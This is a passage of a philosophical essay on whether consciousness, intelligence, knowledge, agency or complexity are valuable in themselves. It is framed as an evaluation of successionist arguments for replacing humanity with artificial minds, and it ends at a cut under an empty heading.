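Hardly anyone denies that some experiences are good or bad because of how they feel. François Kammerer, in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, supports this with the case of Piotr, who wakes every night and spends an hour in the most excruciating pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. He then goes back to sleep and remembers nothing in the morning. The pain never affects his behaviour, mood or health. It still seems terrible, and little besides how it feels could make it so.

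Philosophers disagree about which experiences are good or bad in themselves. Hedonists include only pleasure and pain. Kriegel reports that Willem van der Deijl adds novelty and self-understanding. A hedonist can answer that novelty usually pleases us, and that we value the pleasure rather than the novelty itself.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes something a pleasure. The pleasure of an orgasm and the pleasure of a well-made sentence by George Eliot feel so different that Chris Heathwood thinks they have only our desire for them in common. If he is right, the feeling is valuable partly because somebody wants it. Kriegel is more sympathetic to the reverse explanation, that we want pleasures because of what they are like. He imagines a duplicate of you whose pains feel just like yours but whose pleasures feel like nothing, although they play the same part in its behaviour. The duplicate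 would go back for more cake, as you would, but without enjoying it, and its life seems much worse than yours.

Feeling may not be enough for a good life either. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone the experience of any life they liked, and most people say they would refuse to plug in, even if it offered a little more pleasure than real life. They seem to care about actually writing a book or having a friend, not just feeling as if they had. But Kriegel points out that they assume they would still have experiences outside the machine. He thinks it would be folly to refuse if the alternative were to live as a zombie, with no experience at all. Together, these cases suggest that experience is a necessary part of a good life but not the whole of it.

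Neil Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, is puzzled about where the large value of consciously writing a great book comes from if writing one is worth nothing to a zombie and the illusion of writing one is worth little. Moore would say that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts, but that describes the pattern without explaining it.

### Consciousness as what gives a being a welfare

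*Consciousness Makes Things Matter* (Lee, 2025) explains how consciousness could be important without being good. Lee separates two questions that philosophers often treat as one: what makes a being better or worse off, and what makes it able to be better or worse off at all. His answer to the second is consciousness, a view he calls the phenomenal theory of welfare subjects. He defends a version on which the capacity for experience is enough, so a person in dreamless sleep still counts as a welfare subject.

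The argument starts from the premise that consciousness matters ethically and that we need to explain why. People argue about the moral standing of embryos, patients in vegetative states and AI systems partly because they are unsure whether these are conscious. They also argue far more about eating animals than about eating plants.

Lee's next premise is that the obvious explanations of why consciousness matters fail. One is that consciousness is itself good for whoever has it, but this is controversial, and even people who reject it tend to agree that consciousness matters. Another is that nobody could enjoy pleasure or other goods without consciousness. But nearly everything that is good for us also requires us to consist of atoms, and nobody thinks that consisting of atoms is ethically important. A third is that every conscious being is a welfare subject. But every exact duplicate of Lee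 is also a welfare subject, and nobody thinks that resembling Lee is what matters.

He then argues that when someone dies, she stops being a welfare subject because she loses the capacity for consciousness. This explanation works whether or not she still exists after death. Some philosophers believe that we are our bodies and so go on existing as corpses for a while, but even they don't think that a corpse is doing well or badly.

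The remaining premises concern what a theory of welfare is for. We ask whether someone's life is worth living, or whether she is better off than her neighbour. Lee thinks such questions make little sense about things we assume have no experience, and gives the example of asking whether you are doing better or worse than McDonald's. He also wants a theory to give a single ground for being a welfare subject. A list of unrelated features might fit all our judgments, but it would not explain why those features belong on it.

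Lee concludes that being a welfare subject is the same thing as being conscious. Nearly everyone accepts that welfare subjects matter morally, so every conscious being would matter too. Lee's premises don't strictly entail that the two are the same, because some other feature might fit the premises equally well. But he adds an argument that may be the most persuasive part of the case, though he admits it is speculative. Consciousness concerns how things feel *for* someone, and welfare concerns how good things are *for* someone, so it is natural to think that nothing can be good for a being unless there is already some way things are for it.

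Defenders of plants object that a plant can flourish in sunlight and wither without it, whether or not it feels anything. Lee replies that a liver or a corporation can also do well or badly in this sense. We can't exclude them by requiring a welfare subject to be an organism, because that would also exclude a machine that felt pleasure and pain but had no metabolism, and it would include bacteria. Lee allows that plants may be valuable in themselves, and wrong to destroy, even if nothing is good for them.

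### Siewert's offer

Charles Siewert devised a thought experiment that supports the link between losing consciousness and dying. In Kriegel's retelling, an all-powerful deity offers to satisfy the overwhelming majority of your current desires if you agree to become a zombie. You would keep as much of your thinking and motivation as possible, but you would feel nothing. Siewert thinks accepting would make your life much worse for you.

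In a second version of the offer, the deity kills you after a week as a zombie and replaces you with another zombie grown in a Petri dish, while continuing to satisfy your desires one by one. Kriegel cannot see why you should find this any less appealing than the first version. If he is right, becoming a zombie is as bad for you as dying. You might accept the offer to bring about world peace, but you would be making a sacrifice for other people.

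William Seager told a similar story, in which the devil offers great wealth in exchange for all your experience, and concluded that consciousness has intrinsic value. But the phenomenal theory explains why the offer is horrifying without assuming this. The person who accepts loses every good experience she would have had, and the zombie gets nothing out of the wealth because nothing can be good for a zombie. The offer is therefore good evidence that consciousness is important, but it doesn't show whether bare experience is valuable in itself.

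Levy doubts that it shows even that much. On Levy's reading, the Greeks of Homer's time thought heroic glory was the greatest good. They might have accepted the deity's offer for their own sakes, which would suggest that our horror reflects our culture rather than an insight into value. He admits that they may have thought glory worth dying for, as many soldiers have. In that case they could have agreed with Siewert that becoming a zombie is like death and accepted anyway. Levy's example is a good reason not to rely only on the offer, but it doesn't show that the verdict is wrong.

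### Vulcans

Siewert's zombies have desires but no experience. David Chalmers describes Vulcans, named after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*, who are conscious and have desires but feel no happiness, suffering, pleasure or pain. They may still value and pursue goals such as advancing science, helping those around them or building a family.

Chalmers thinks that killing a Vulcan would be monstrous, but others disagree. Joshua Shepherd's *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (2024) describes David DeGrazia's example of angels who do what is right for its own sake but have no feelings. DeGrazia doubts that a being has anything at stake if it doesn't care emotionally whether its aims succeed. Shepherd finds both judgments somewhat compelling.

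On the phenomenal theory, Vulcans are welfare subjects because they are conscious, but the theory does not specify what makes a Vulcan's life go well or badly. If only pleasure and pain affect welfare, every Vulcan's life is worth zero to the Vulcan, whatever it discovers, since Vulcans feel neither. If achievement or the satisfaction of desire also counts, a Vulcan scientist may have an excellent life. A hedonist who accepts the phenomenal theory can still condemn killing a Vulcan, but not on the grounds that the Vulcan's future would have been good for it.

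Lee thinks that something can be a welfare subject even if its welfare can only be zero. He imagines a creature called Zero that can experience only grey and has no desires or knowledge. He compares it to a photon, which has an electric charge that is always zero, whereas it makes no sense to ask for the charge of the number three. Similarly, Zero's life is worse than a life in paradise and better than a life in hell, so it has a place on the welfare scale. Lee concedes that the case is not obvious and thinks the best theory of the clearer cases should decide it.

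Chalmers mentions a Vulcan's "rich conscious life" as a reason it might matter more than Zero, but Shepherd doubts that richness explains the difference. If we added colours, sounds, touches and thoughts to Zero's slight brightness one at a time, and each addition were worthless, it is unclear why many of them together would be valuable. Shepherd also imagines brain tissue, grown in a laboratory, that passively receives a stream of vivid images. Such a mind might be beautiful in its way, but it would seem to have no more interests than a plant.

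The best explanation Shepherd finds is that consciousness puts a being in direct contact with things of value, perhaps including itself and certain moral facts. But a zombie could also know that a painting is beautiful or that a sacrifice is noble. Unless conscious contact is special in some way, the explanation applies to zombies as well as Vulcans.

### Mattering without experience

Levy (2014) argues in *The value of consciousness* that much of what matters to us and about us depends on what our mental states do and represent, and that they could do and represent the same things without being phenomenally conscious. According to Kriegel, the argument relies on the theory that a person's life goes well when her desires are satisfied. A parent's desire that her children flourish is satisfied if they flourish, whether or not she ever feels anything about it. So on this theory, how well a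 life goes depends mostly on how the world is.

Siewert intends the offer as a counterexample, since the deity would satisfy nearly all your desires and yet leave you worse off. He adds that we often want experiences themselves, such as the feeling of sun on our cheeks, and no zombie could have them. Levy answers that everybody has some hopeless desires. He will never play football for Arsenal, and that doesn't prevent him from having a good life.

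Lee has a better reply, which works even if a zombie can satisfy all its desires. A zombie or even a thermostat might have satisfied desires, in some thin sense, while only conscious beings benefit from them, just as objects have mass everywhere but have weight only when gravity acts on them. This is coherent, but Levy can fairly ask why consciousness should make the difference. Physicists can explain how gravity gives a mass its weight, but nobody has a comparable account of how consciousness turns a satisfied desire into a benefit.

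Levy's 2024 paper makes a broader case for access consciousness. Information is access conscious when it is available throughout a mind for reasoning, speech and action. A machine could have this without phenomenal consciousness, that is, without feeling anything. Levy argues that people often use phenomenal consciousness to explain what access consciousness could explain. Kriegel holds that conscious beings deserve respect because nobody else can have their particular experiences. But nobody else can have my particular thought about giraffes either, whether or not having it feels like anything.

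Levy makes a similar criticism of Gwen Bradford, who imagines a prisoner who badly wants his children to flourish but cannot find out whether they do. She thinks he would be much better off if he were aware that they were flourishing. Levy replies that the prisoner lacks information, which doesn't have to be phenomenally conscious. Levy is right about the case as Bradford tells it, but we can change it so that the prisoner becomes a zombie on Monday and receives a letter on Tuesday with the news that his children are flourishing. The prisoner now has the information and will say that he is relieved, but he feels no relief. It is hard to believe that the letter has made him much better off, but if it has, feeling matters less than most people think.

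Levy also objects on moral grounds. Mice are almost certainly conscious. If consciousness alone gave a being the kind of dignity that makes it wrong to sacrifice it for the greater good, we could not trap mice to protect a grain store, even if many people depended on the grain. Richness of experience may not give human beings a higher moral status either. Some mantis shrimps have between 12 and 16 kinds of light-sensitive cell, compared with our three, so their visual experience may be richer than ours.

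This is a serious problem for Kriegel, who bases dignity on consciousness. It is not a problem for Lee's theory, which implies only that things can go well or badly for a mouse, and leaves open how much a mouse has to gain or lose and what rights it has. Levy allows that phenomenal consciousness, or how things feel, may contribute to a good life and to moral standing, but he doubts that it is the main basis of either and thinks its role may be minor. *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious* (Levy, 2020) applies the same idea to insects, whose mental states might give them moral standing even if they feel nothing. Others propose agency or desire as an alternative basis for moral standing.

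### If consciousness is an illusion

Kammerer's argument starts from illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. Illusionists accept that people wince, complain and try to escape when someone hurts them, but deny that there is anything it is like to be in pain. They say that introspection misleads us into thinking there is.

If illusionists are right that phenomenal consciousness does not exist, and if nothing is good or bad without it, then nothing has ever been good or bad, including torture. An illusionist who still thinks torture is bad must therefore accept that things can matter without phenomenal consciousness.

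Kammerer does not think that this saves ordinary morality without difficulty. If an illusionist says that felt pain would be bad if it existed, and that the unfelt states we actually have are bad for some other reason, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two were equally bad, so torture is probably less bad than we thought. If she instead denies that felt pain would be bad at all, she has to explain away the obvious verdict about Piotr. Kammerer also imagines Piotr's zombie twin, who feels nothing at night but still judges that everything is awful and desperately wants it to stop. Many people will have some sympathy for the twin, though perhaps only because it is hard to imagine his state without imagining pain.

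Many philosophers would instead treat illusionism's uncomfortable moral consequences as a reason to reject it. Galen Strawson has complained that if the illusionist Daniel Dennett were right, no one would ever really have suffered. Most people are far more confident that suffering is real than they are of any theory of mind. Kammerer doubts that such consequences are good evidence against illusionism. But the conclusion that experience is unnecessary for value is only as secure as illusionism, which remains a minority view.

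*Ethics Without Sentience* (Kammerer 2022) relies on a much more popular assumption, materialism about the mind. Kammerer argues that if materialism is true, phenomenal consciousness is probably not especially significant, and we should move towards an ethics without sentience. One of his reasons is that we think experience is important because of how it appears in introspection, and on a materialist view introspection gives us a poor idea of what experience is. Another is that if consciousness is a physical process, there may be no fact about exactly which creatures have it.

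The same doubts apply to desire, the most obvious replacement for experience. No sharp line separates systems that have desires from systems that don't, and our own desires probably seem important to us partly because we feel them. A materialist can also say that introspection misleads us about the nature of pain but not about its badness, just as people knew that fire hurt long before they knew what fire was. Leonard Dung has defended the moral importance of sentience against Kammerer, who maintains in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024) that the problem remains. Kammerer has given materialists a reason to be less confident about the special importance of experience, but he does not seem to have given them a better candidate.

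### What a successionist can take from each claim

If experience as such is good, successionists could justify replacing humanity with a large enough number of conscious successors, even if those successors were neither happy nor clever. A galaxy of machines that saw a slight brightness forever, or had a mild toothache, could be better than human civilisation. Few successionists would welcome either outcome. Faggella hopes for bliss, which suggests that he values particular experiences and not just experience as such.

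If only some experiences are good, the successors must have good ones for their consciousness to be valuable, and their bad experiences reduce that value. Showing that they are conscious would not be enough, since a galaxy of conscious Vulcans might contain no pleasure.

The claim that a being can matter without experience is the most useful one for successionists who, like Sutton, do not require a successor to be conscious. If it is true, critics need a further argument to show that a galaxy of unfeeling machines would be worthless. Levy expects us to have good reason soon to treat some AI systems as moral beings. But this, like Page's appeal to equal standing, would not show that they should take over.

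On the phenomenal theory, conscious machines would be moral patients, and their lives could go well or badly. But more consciousness does not by itself make a world better. A trillion creatures like Zero would add nothing to the galaxy's total welfare, and a trillion machines with slightly worse lives than Zero's would reduce it. A successionist who accepts the theory therefore has to show that the machines' lives would go well enough to make up for whatever humanity would lose.

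## Whether intelligence is valuable in itself

Successionists who do not require a successor to be conscious need something else to make its world worth having, and intelligence is the obvious candidate. Sutton counts the design of intelligent minds among the four great stages of the universe. People who praise intelligence often also mean curiosity, good judgement or wisdom, so we should start with a definition that leaves these out.

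### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots alike. They took well-known informal definitions of human intelligence and extracted a common idea, an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the idea into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

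The agent, π, is formally a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the probability of each action. The formula doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent, so π could be a computer program or a person pressing buttons. An environment, μ, is a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward. E contains every environment that a computer could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.

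V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. One of Legg and Hutter's environments gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. An agent that alternates between "up" and "down" collects all the available reward, while an agent that always chooses "up" collects none.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one in a million, so success in the first counts 1,024 times as much. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. The agent's score, Υ (upsilon), is the sum of its weighted rewards.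 The weights add up to at most 1, as do the rewards in each environment, so no agent can score above 1.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. AIXI scores highest. It is an ideal agent that considers every environment it might be in, weights each by how simple it is and how well it fits the evidence, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

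*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a critical assessment from 2025, approves of measuring intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That objection may be right, and weighting the environments differently would change how agents rank. But new weights would not make the measure sensitive to anything an agent feels. They could make it sensitive to kindness only if someone made an ethical choice to give extra weight to environments that reward kindness.

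### Intelligence and bad ends

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. To build one, we could take an agent that scores almost as high as AIXI on Υ and connect its reward to a paperclip counter, so that it earns half a point for the first paperclip, a quarter for the second, and so on. The agent would then start turning the galaxy into paperclips. Its score would still be nearly the highest possible, because Υ depends on how well the agent would do in every environment, not on which one it is in.

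Whether a paperclip maximizer counts as intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition depends on where it gets its goal. In their framework, the environment supplies the goal through rewards. A machine with a built-in desire for paperclips that ignored every other reward would score poorly, however skilled it was at making paperclips. But this seems to be a side effect of how their formula represents goals, since we would ordinarily call a machine intelligent if it could outwit humanity.

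Because Υ measures what an agent would do, an agent keeps its score even when it does nothing. We can therefore apply Moore's isolation test and imagine a near-perfect agent alone in a universe that never sends it an observation or a reward. It is hard to see why that universe would be better than one containing only a rock. If giving the agent problems to solve would make the universe better, the added value seems to come from solving them.

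The more intelligent choice can also have the worse outcome, as in a game that Legg and Hutter describe. A man points to twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and asks "Yes or no?" In each of the first twelve rounds, a player who says yes gets the note, so a sensible player says yes in the thirteenth. But the man shoots anyone who says yes in that round. A less intelligent player who has not noticed the pattern may say no and survive. The sensible player made the more intelligent choice, so anyone who thinks intelligence is good in itself must find something good in that choice, even though it killed him.

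Kant wrote at the start of *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* that understanding, wit and judgement are good in many respects, but can become "extremely evil and harmful" if the person who uses them does not have a good will. He added that a villain's cold-bloodedness makes him both more dangerous and more abominable in our eyes. So Kant would think worse of a cool villain than of a hot-headed one, even if both did the same damage.

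This doesn't prove that intelligence is only a means. Kant makes a similar point about happiness, saying that an impartial spectator could take no satisfaction in watching a being without a good will prosper forever, yet most people still think happiness is good for its own sake. Perhaps intelligence is too, but only in someone who uses it well. On that view, the maximiser's intelligence would have no value, and a successionist would have to show that the successors had good wills as well as intelligence.

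Intelligence is useful, though it may not be as safe as people assume. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) distinguishes its value for a species' survival from its usefulness and its intrinsic value. Horseshoe crabs, which have nothing like general intelligence, have lasted over 450 million years. That is roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, which already faces dangers of its own making. Klotz also grants that intelligence makes possible things that many people consider good in themselves, such as scientific understanding, art and moral reasoning. But freedom may be necessary for these things too, and Moore thought freedom had no value on its own. The best case for the intrinsic value of intelligence therefore has to show that intelligence is part of what makes these things good, and not just something they require.

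### Knowledge

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) holds that we think a good character or "an intelligent understanding of the world" is at least as good in itself as pleasure. He lists three main goods, which are virtue, knowledge and, with some limits, pleasure. He argues for knowledge by comparing two universes whose inhabitants are equally virtuous and happy, but in one of them people understand far more about the nature and laws of their universe. He thinks nobody could doubt that this one is better.

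Ross sometimes writes "intelligence" where his list has "knowledge", for example when he describes our duty to improve other people's condition. But he seems to value understanding rather than the ability to acquire it. If so, a woman with an enormous talent for physics who never learns any lacks a good that a slow student has once he understands why the planets move in ellipses.

The argument relies on readers sharing Ross's conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* explains that Ross treated the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people as the data of ethics, much as sense-perceptions are the data of a natural science. Well-educated people have spent years acquiring knowledge, so they may overrate it. Klotz has a similar worry about humans in general, because those who rank general intelligence so highly all possess it and tend to measure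 success by things it is good at producing.

The suspicion of bias is reasonable, but some evidence for Ross's view doesn't depend on scholars' regard for their own work. Many people want to know whether a partner has been unfaithful, even when they expect the answer to hurt and don't plan to act on it. They seem to want the truth for its own sake. This supports the value of knowing certain things about one's own life more than the value of knowing a great many things about the universe.

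### Rational nature

In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka holds that the best human life develops human nature to a high degree, and that reason is an essential part of that nature. People develop theoretical reason by forming well-grounded beliefs, and practical reason by forming and carrying out plans. Hurka thinks some beliefs and plans are worth more than others because they have a wider scope and organise more of a person's other beliefs or plans. On this view, knowing a law that explains thousands of facts is better than knowing the number of hairs on one's arm, and completing a great project is better than satisfying a series of whims.

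Like Ross, Hurka values what people do with their intelligence. But on his account, what is good for a being depends on its nature. Developing reason is good for humans because they are essentially rational, while an oak isn't defective because it can't reason. It is unclear what this implies about machines. If what is good for a machine is to develop its own nature, the paperclip maximiser might live a perfect life by making paperclips. If reason is instead good wherever it occurs, its value doesn't come from any being's nature, and Hurka's explanation of why it is good no longer applies.

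Kant gives a different reason for valuing rational beings, which is that rational nature "exists as end in itself". He includes every rational being, not only humans. He calls beings without reason things, which have worth only as means, and rational beings persons, whom nobody may use merely as a means. His principle is that we should never treat humanity merely as a means. According to an editor's note to the *Groundwork*, "humanity" here means the capacity to set ends, find means to them and organise them into a whole, as distinct from "personality", the capacity to give ourselves moral laws and to be accountable for following them.

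An agent could get the maximum score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence without fully having either capacity. AIXI chooses intermediate goals, such as finding iron ore if it needs paperclips, but its final goal is always to maximise reward, and it never considers whether reward is worth having. If setting ends includes choosing a final goal, the most intelligent possible agent by Legg and Hutter's measure isn't a person in Kant's sense, though a much less intelligent creature that can ask whether its aims are decent might be.

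### A society with nobody there

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes a society with astonishing wealth and technology, full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth. Nobody in it is conscious or has a welfare that matters morally. He calls it "a Disneyland without children". Most readers find it desolate, which suggests that intelligence and achievement are worth little or nothing on their own.

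But the description makes this verdict too easy to reach. An empty amusement park is obviously pointless because amusement parks exist for their visitors. An observatory that kept making discoveries after its astronomers had died would seem less absurd. Bostrom also stipulates that there is nobody whose welfare matters, which is part of what defenders of unfeeling machines dispute. A fair test would remove only the experience and leave open whether things can still go well or badly for the machines.

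Ross thought nothing in a universe without minds would be good in itself. Whether he must call this society worthless depends on whether the machines have minds. They store true conclusions, have good evidence for them and use them to predict eclipses, and some philosophers would call that knowledge. But the people in Ross's two universes have pleasures as well as knowledge, and we naturally imagine that they find their discoveries fascinating. Without that fascination, the machines' knowledge resembles a library that adds to its own collection. Moore could explain this by saying that understanding makes a conscious life better but has little value by itself. In *The Ideal*, he held that the most valuable things we know of are certain states of consciousness, above all personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty, which gives no support to anyone who would be content with the machines'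 theorems.

The machines do better on Hurka's measure, because their theories might explain everything from quarks to galaxies and their plans might coordinate a million stars. If they can have beliefs and intentions without consciousness, he seems forced to say either that their society is magnificent or that reason is valuable only in conscious beings. He could easily say the second, since consciousness is at least as plausible a part of human nature as reason is. But then his theory would not help a successionist who welcomes machines without consciousness.

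Kant's view may be the most favourable, because its definition of humanity as the capacity to set ends does not mention feeling. Kant even says that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of inclinations, meaning desires and needs. If the machines could choose their ends and hold themselves to moral laws, a Kantian would have strong reason to treat them as persons, and would think it wrong to dismantle them for their metal. But Kant's claim about dignity gives nobody a reason to create more rational beings, including such machines.

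### Agency and desire

Some philosophers think the members of Bostrom's society might matter morally even if they feel nothing. In his 2019 book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, Shelly Kagan imagines that we discover a civilisation of robots that evolved naturally on another planet. They have families, friends, politics, art and music, and they make elaborate plans, but we correctly conclude from our best science that they feel nothing. A scientist from Earth captures a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother runs up and begs him to let her child go. Kagan thinks it would be wrong for the scientist to continue, and concludes that agency can give a being moral standing without sentience.

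The story is moving partly because a pleading mother is a familiar sight. Readers may say they accept that she feels nothing and still respond to the grief they imagine. Suppose instead that the robot is a grey box that wants to complete a catalogue of asteroids and sends the scientist a short message asking him not to open it. The box may have as much agency as the mother, but far fewer people will feel that the scientist does something terrible by opening it. If agency is what matters, replacing the mother with the box should make no difference.

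Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini apply a similar idea to existing technology in *AI Wellbeing*. They focus on language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, and record their observations, goals and plans in ordinary sentences. They argue that several leading theories imply that such agents have beliefs and desires. If a life goes well to the extent that one's desires are satisfied, some of these agents may already have lives that go well or badly. They also question whether a being must be phenomenally conscious to have wellbeing.

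Much depends on what a desire is. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on. He is just disposed to turn it on. Locking all the radios away doesn't seem bad for him, except that he may find it annoying. So a disposition to bring something about is not enough for a desire whose frustration is bad for the person who has it. A language agent whose records include the sentence "I want to organise a party" may be more like this man than like someone who is looking forward to a party.

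In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, published by Qureshi and Wiblin, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggested that the desires that matter may be those backed by positive or negative emotions. That would explain why locking up the radios does the man no harm. But Mogensen also thinks there are some reasons to believe that a being could have emotions without being conscious. If so, requiring emotion would not settle whether a machine that isn't conscious can have desires that matter.

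The simplest objection to basing moral standing on desire is that a frustrated desire harms nobody if the frustration isn't felt. If we switch off the box before it completes its catalogue, it will not be disappointed, and nothing will ever seem worse to it. Defenders of the desire view reply that frustration doesn't have to be felt to be bad. Suppose a man's wife and friends secretly despise him, but hide it so well that he dies happy. Many people think his life went worse than he knew, because he wanted real affection and did not get it.

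This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every harm must be an experience. But it does not show that a being with no experiences can be harmed, because the deceived man is conscious and enjoyed his false friendships. Defenders of the desire view can fairly ask why he must be conscious to be harmed if his consciousness played no part in the harm. Perhaps it did play a part, since the betrayal spoils something he cared about and enjoyed. Whether the box can be harmed remains open, though the claim that it is worse off seems more doubtful than the claim that the man is.

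Mogensen also describes how a being could have moral standing without having welfare. If it is autonomous, meaning roughly that it can direct its life by rational reflection, it might be wrong to interfere with its choices even if nothing could benefit or harm it. Many philosophers think that autonomy requires second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires, such as a dieter's wish not to want cake. Some add that an autonomous being must not have acquired its values through manipulation. Training an AI system may look like manipulation, but Mogensen notes that parents also shape their children's values, and he is unsure how different the two are.

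Mogensen suspects that autonomy requires consciousness. An autonomous being must be rational, so its beliefs must have some justification, and conscious experience may be what provides it. For example, seeing rain gives a person a reason to believe that it is raining. But a reliable rain sensor might give a machine an equally good reason, and Mogensen doesn't regard the question as settled.

Even if desire or autonomy gives a machine moral standing, this doesn't make intelligence valuable in itself. On a simple desire theory, intelligence matters as a means of satisfying desires. A more intelligent machine may be better at getting what it wants, but if an unintelligent machine wants only one modest thing and gets it, its life could hardly go better.

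### Whether cleverer beings count for more

Intelligence comes in degrees, so anyone who thinks it gives a being moral standing has to decide whether more intelligence gives more standing. If it does, a superintelligent machine could count for more than a human being. But then a gifted physicist would also count for more than a bus driver. If both were drowning, we would have a reason to save the physicist first, even if she were never going to do any more physics. Legg and Hutter remark that debates about intelligence tests have been so heated because "how we measure and value humans" is at stake.

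Their own measure would make a strange moral scale. They point out that much of the human brain specialises in signals from human senses, and wonder whether people might not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms. They think only experiments could tell. But surely we don't need experiments to know whether a person matters more than such an algorithm.

Kagan accepts a hierarchy, though he bases it on a broader set of mental capacities than problem-solving. He thinks people count for more than dogs, and dogs for more than fish, because people have more sophisticated lives and minds. He also accepts that beings with much greater capacities than ours could in principle have a higher status. In practice, he prefers a few broad levels to a precise score for every individual. Ordinary adults would all belong on the same level, because the differences among them are small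 compared with those between species.

This avoids ranking the physicist above the bus driver in practice, but it seems to get the right answer for the wrong reason. Most people who believe in equality think that the physicist's talent has no bearing on how much she matters, not that it makes her slightly more important and we should round the difference down. The broad levels also would not protect humans from a successor, because a superintelligence might exceed us by enough to belong in a level of its own.

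In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls showed how a capacity that varies between people could still support equal standing. Points inside a circle lie at different distances from the centre, but all are equally inside it. Rawls calls a feature like being inside the circle a range property. He proposed that people are owed equal justice if they have, to at least a minimal degree, the capacity for a conception of their own good and for a sense of justice. On this view, someone with an exceptional sense of justice has no greater claim than someone who only just meets the minimum. Rawls included children, who will ordinarily develop the capacity.

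Critics ask why reaching the minimum should matter so much if going further beyond it doesn't matter at all. A superintelligence might also set its own minimum, too high for us to meet. The best answer is that a being reaches the minimum when it can do something that other beings can also do, such as understand fair terms and keep to them. Anyone who can make and keep a promise can take part in promising, and a philosopher who has written books about promises has no stronger claim than anyone else to have promises to her kept. If superintelligent machines could cooperate fairly with us, both they and we would have a claim to equal treatment, and their greater intelligence alone would not justify excluding us.

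A hierarchy wouldn't automatically justify replacement either. Most people think a human counts for more than a dog, but few think this entitles humans to exterminate dogs. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, describes the temptation to argue that we should "let the better intelligence win" and hand over the leadership of the universe. He replies that only beings with a central nervous system can feel pain and love, and so fully understand what their actions do to others. He offers little support for his claim that nobody could ever manufacture or simulate such a system. But the argument he opposes is weak even without that claim, because being the cleverest person in a hospital doesn't give anyone the right to run it or decide who should be in it.

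### Complexity, entropy and potentia

Successionists sometimes say they value something more fundamental than intelligence, such as complexity. People do care about many complex things, including brains, rainforests and cities. But complexity has several precise definitions, and the most famous one, Kolmogorov complexity, is a poor measure of value because it ranks a page of random letters above a page of *Hamlet*. It measures the length of the shortest program that can print something. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a trillion random digits have high complexity because there is usually no shorter way to specify them than to list them.

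Entropy is no better as a measure of value. It is greatest when matter and energy have spread out evenly and nothing more can happen, so a galaxy at maximum entropy would contain no brains or cities. Verdon's version of accelerationism is about producing entropy quickly rather than reaching that final state, but a star produces vast amounts of it without any life. If we instead value the least entropy, the ideal is something like a perfect crystal at absolute zero, which also contains no life.

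Defenders of complexity can reply that they don't mean randomness. Several measures of structure are low for both perfect order and pure chance, and peak somewhere between them. Charles Bennett's logical depth is, roughly, how long a computer would take to produce an object from its shortest description. A string of zeros and a random string are both shallow, because the program only has to print the zeros or copy out the random string. A table of the moon's future positions is deeper, because it may come from a few short laws and a great deal of calculation.

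Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette studied a different measure by simulating cream as it mixes into coffee. They blurred pictures of the simulated cup and checked how far a computer could compress them. The pictures were simple at first, when the cream sat on top of the coffee, became more complex as tendrils of cream curled through the cup, and were simple again once the liquid was uniformly brown. The universe may be similar, with its most interesting period between a smooth beginning and a smooth end.

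These measures avoid the objection from random strings, but structure in this sense does not seem to be good in itself. The brain of an animal in agony may be just as intricate as that of a contented one. The malaria parasite has an elaborate life cycle that takes it through a mosquito, a human liver and human blood, but nobody thinks we should preserve malaria in humans for the sake of that cycle. If structure had great value, we would at least feel torn about eliminating the disease.

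Valuing complexity also has odd implications for identical copies. A program that prints a string twice can be only slightly longer than one that prints it once, so an exact copy adds almost nothing to Kolmogorov complexity or similar measures of description length. Imagine two identical hospital wards full of people in pain. Relieving everyone in both wards would obviously be better than relieving everyone in only one. But relieving the second ward as well would add hardly any complexity, and relieving only one might even leave the world more complex, because the two wards would then differ.

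Faggella's "potentia" may avoid some of these problems because it concerns the powers of living things, not the length of a description, and a random string has no powers. But the abilities to deceive and torture are also powers, and a creature that acquired them would have a wider range of powers than before. If Faggella leaves them out, he needs some other standard to tell good powers from bad ones, and that standard, more than potentia, would determine what is valuable.

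A sympathetic reader could understand potentia as an open-ended process in which life develops new forms while respecting the individuals who take part. That is much more attractive than maximising a quantity, largely because it includes respect for individuals. Anyone arguing for replacing humanity would therefore have to explain how replacing individuals could be a way of respecting them.

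## Whether value is the same from every standpoint

Successionists usually conclude that everyone, humans included, has reason to welcome artificial minds that would have more than we do of what makes a life valuable. Even if they are right about what makes a life valuable and about how much of it these minds would have, the conclusion follows only if value gives everyone the same aim. A father can admit that his neighbour's daughter is kinder and happier than his own and still think he has more reason to save his own if both girls fall into a river.

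### Shared and separate aims

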